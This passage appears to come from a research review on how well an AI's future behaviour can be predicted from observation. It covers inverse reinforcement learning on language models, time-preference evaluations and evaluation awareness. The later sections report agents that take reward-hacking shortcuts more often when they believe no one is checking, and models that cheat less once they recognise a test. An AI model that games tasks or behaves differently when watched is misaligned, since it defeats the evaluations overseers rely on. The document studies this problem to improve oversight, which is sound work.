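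IRL usually assumes the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct and infers the reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer can see how much reward an AI system collects but doesn't know what the system believes about environments where it hasn't been observed.

Predicting an AI's choices from its past behaviour depends on two main assumptions. The first is competence, called *grounding*, meaning that the AI correctly predicts the results of each possible decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The second is optimality, meaning that the AI makes the decision it expects to bring the most reward. The observer must also have seen the results of every decision, so the AI must have tried each one at times.

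These assumptions settle what the AI expects to happen in the familiar environment, but not why it expects it. Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure is either controlled or uncontrolled. These figures follow from Bellot and colleagues' own example:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 40% | 100% | 50% |
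| Uncontrolled | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Overall, 60% of patients recover on A and 40% on B, so the AI prescribes A. A hospital then starts giving every patient a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already controlled. The other 60% may still respond differently from those patients, because whatever raised their blood pressure, such as poor fitness, may also affect their recovery.

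One AI might believe that, with the new drug, A would cure two-thirds of this 60% and B would cure none. It would expect 80% of all patients to recover on A and 20% on B, so it would prescribe A. Another AI might believe that A would cure none of the 60% and B would cure all of them. It would expect 40% of all patients to recover on A and 80% on B, so it would prescribe B. The two AIs agree about every patient in the original data, so they behaved the same way in the past.

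Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. When the reward is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, and the AI has no other information about the patient, it will certainly not choose d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, recovery) − [P_d*(z, recovery) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

z is the condition that the new environment imposes, P_d(z, recovery) is the share of the original patients who were in that condition and recovered on d, and P_d*(z) is the share who were in that condition. The first term is calculated as if d fails for everyone else, and the bracket as if d* works for everyone else. If d is still better, the AI would not choose d* under any beliefs that fit the data.

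For A against B this gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and for B against A it gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer can't rule out either treatment, and the AI's estimate of A's lead over B could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out B if blood pressure had been controlled in more than two-thirds of the original patients.

Weaker assumptions widen the range:

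| What the observer assumes or knows | A's possible lead over B, points |
|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold and the drug fixes blood pressure | −40 to +80 |
| The AI's beliefs about the original patients may be off by up to 0.1 | −55 to +88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient has recovered | −64 to +82 |
| The 40% share will become 90%, for unknown reasons | −55 to +100 |
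| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −100 to +100 |

The second row comes from a random search that missed the exact limits, −60 and +90. If the AI also ignores differences smaller than some amount λ, the observer can rule out a treatment only when the other is guaranteed to be better by more than λ. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range, as it did for rewards, and so does knowing more about what causes what.

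Some of an AI's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, however much of it an observer sees. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as fair in the AI's view if the AI thinks the result would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is consistent both with an AI that believes its decisions are perfectly fair and with one that believes they are far from fair.

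Finding the right reward is therefore not enough to predict behaviour in a new environment. In the IRL example of the rewired cart, the forecast that the operator would switch buttons depended on the operator knowing about the rewiring. Even an observer who knows the AI's beliefs is back to a range of −100 to +100 if they have no idea how the measured reward relates to what the AI is pursuing.

### Recovering the reward behind a language model's training

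Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. When researchers do this training themselves, they know the reward and can check whether IRL recovers it.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then looked for a weighted sum of the language model's features that would score harmless text above toxic text. The recovered rewards sorted held-out comments into toxic and harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But the comments came from a public data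 set, so these figures measure how well the rewards recognise toxicity and don't test how well they predict what the models write.

Retraining a model on its recovered reward is a better test. When Joselowitz and colleagues did this with the smaller model, its probability of writing something toxic fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, the original training had only reduced this probability from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little change in behaviour to reproduce.

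Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, they describe eight rewards that performed about equally well but scored texts differently. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mostly gave large rewards to harmless text. All eight came from one training run and had the same form, so they are only a small sample of the rewards that would fit. They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped the model.

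Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL to track all the rewards that might fit. Their data were pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after. They added the pairs in five rounds, and the range of plausible rewards narrowed each time. On a separate helpfulness task, the recovered reward was higher for the trained model's response in about 73% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

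The researchers then retrained a model on the average reward from each round. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing broken, evasive fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. A reward that fits existing text can fail when a model optimises it, because the model starts to produce text unlike anything in the data.

Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty about the reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. High uncertainty is therefore a useful warning that a text is unlike the training data, but the correlation follows almost automatically from their model. A weighted sum multiplies the uncertainty in each weight by the size of the feature, so unusual texts get uncertain scores. Narrowing the set of possible rewards also can't show that the true reward is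 a weighted sum of these features. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the set differently, by focusing on pairs for which the recovered reward is wrong or uncertain.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, define the reward by how much training changed the probability of each response:

R(response) = α log [π_after(response) / π_before(response)] + constant

This is the reward that always fits, α log π, measured relative to the model before training. It is more informative here because each response counts as a single choice with no future, so there is no discount factor to find and potential shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. If α is known, the probabilities therefore determine how the reward ranks responses to the same prompt. But the formula describes only what this round of training changed, not the tendencies the model already had.

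Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairs. They then retrained the original model on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the first trained model. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart. This is good evidence that the recovered reward reproduces the effects of training, but it doesn't test prediction in unfamiliar situations, because the retrained model had the same starting point and training procedure as the first.

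### Would a language model rather wait?

Researchers measure language models' time preferences with questions designed for people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The models' answers implied a hyperbolic discount rate k below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is equivalent to at least $87 today for the models and about $72 for people.

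But the answers changed when the models wrote out their reasoning first. A model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased, and one with 8 billion became more patient.

A second set of 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Without a deadline, an exponential agent that cared only about the money would wait for $100,000 if its yearly γ were above 0.84. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time and no discount factor could justify waiting. The study's main model, a small one called Qwen3-4B, still chose the later sum about half the time, and its answer depended on the order of the options.

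Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same prompts to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, almost always chose the option that could arrive in time (95% to 100% of cases). The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the expected pattern of choosing to wait more often as the extra payment grew or the delay shrank. *EconEvals* (2025) gave models a choice between $100 now and another sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It calculated an interest rate only for models whose answers were consistent enough, so its results leave out the models that no single rate describes.

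Even consistent answers may not reflect the model's own preferences. The *EconEvals* prompt asks the model to choose on behalf of a user. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model attributed its answers to research on how impatient people usually are. Such explanations may be wrong, but this one deserves serious consideration because the model never receives the money. A k estimated from its answers could reflect the model's estimate of how impatient a typical person is.

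A single discount factor may summarise some models' answers to one kind of question, but there is little reason to expect it to apply to other prompts. These answers are even weaker evidence of how long a coding agent will work towards a distant goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

### Tests that the model recognises

Predicting an AI's behaviour from tests assumes that it follows the same policy when it isn't being tested. This assumption can fail even if the AI's reward never changes. Suppose a coding agent can finish a task honestly for a reward of 0 or take a shortcut for a reward of 3, with a penalty of 5 if someone is checking. With α = 1, an agent that is 95% sure of being checked expects a reward of 3 − 4.75 = −1.75 from the shortcut and takes it 15% of the time. In ordinary use, where the agent thinks the chance of being checked is 10%, it expects a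 reward of 2.5 and takes the shortcut 92% of the time. An observer who saw only the tests and ignored the agent's beliefs would infer that it dislikes shortcuts and predict that it would take them 15% of the time in ordinary use too.

The same problem follows from Bellot and colleagues' formula. If the AI recognises every test and all the data come from tests, then none of the data come from situations where it thinks it is not being tested. P_d(z) is then close to zero for every decision, and the observer cannot rule anything out.

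Models often recognise when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that many models state that they are being evaluated, guess what the test is for and occasionally change their behaviour as a result. Suspicion alone doesn't make a test misleading, because a model may suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. Tests may also be representative if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use.

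To find out whether a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers can change how much a situation looks like a test while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an environment built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. In log-odds, the line had about twelve times as much effect on the newer model.

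Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The model seems to behave better when it recognises a test, though peralice calls the work very tentative, and the 34% and 7% figures come from a single environment.

Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what a test was for. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it.

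These findings are compatible with peralice's, because the line peralice added also hinted at the purpose of the test. Together they suggest that an observer needs to know both whether the model thinks it is being tested and what it thinks the test is measuring. They also mean we can't correct for the problem by assuming models always behave worse in real use.

### What evidence from inside the model can add

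The limits Bellot and colleagues describe apply to observers who see only behaviour. Researchers studying an AI system can also read its written reasoning and examine or change its internal activity. Hsu and Arnesen used written reasoning to learn how models interpreted a test's purpose. But the UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring AI systems possible are weakening.

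Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for time preference inside Qwen3-4B. In one method, *activation patching*, they copied one component's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the model's choice changed. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the range covers just over half of the model's 36 layers, but several methods also picked out the same component in layer 24.

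A simple classifier could read the model's preference from layer 26 with 99% accuracy, but changing the preference worked better at layer 22. Adding a "long-term" signal at layer 22 multiplied the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer by 3.4, while a similar change at layer 26 had a much weaker effect. Information that is easy to read from a layer therefore does not necessarily drive the choice there.

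The deadline prompts show a similar gap. The model's internal activity ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries, but its choices ignored the deadline about half the time. An observer who found this ordering and assumed the model used it would have predicted much better decisions than it made.

Beigi and colleagues also looked at internal features, but in the network that represents the recovered reward, not in the language model. They found 22 features linked to a bias towards long answers, including ones for repetition and needless caveats. These features explain what the recovered reward favours, but they can't show whether the language model represents its goals in the same way. The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for problems that nobody has anticipated.

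Evidence from inside the model can still help where behaviour leaves a specific question open. For the medical AI, the observer only needs to know how many of the 60% the AI expects each of the two treatments to cure once the new drug has controlled their blood pressure. Researchers who could read those two numbers inside the model could predict its prescriptions. To check that they had found the right numbers, they could change them and see whether the prescriptions changed as predicted.
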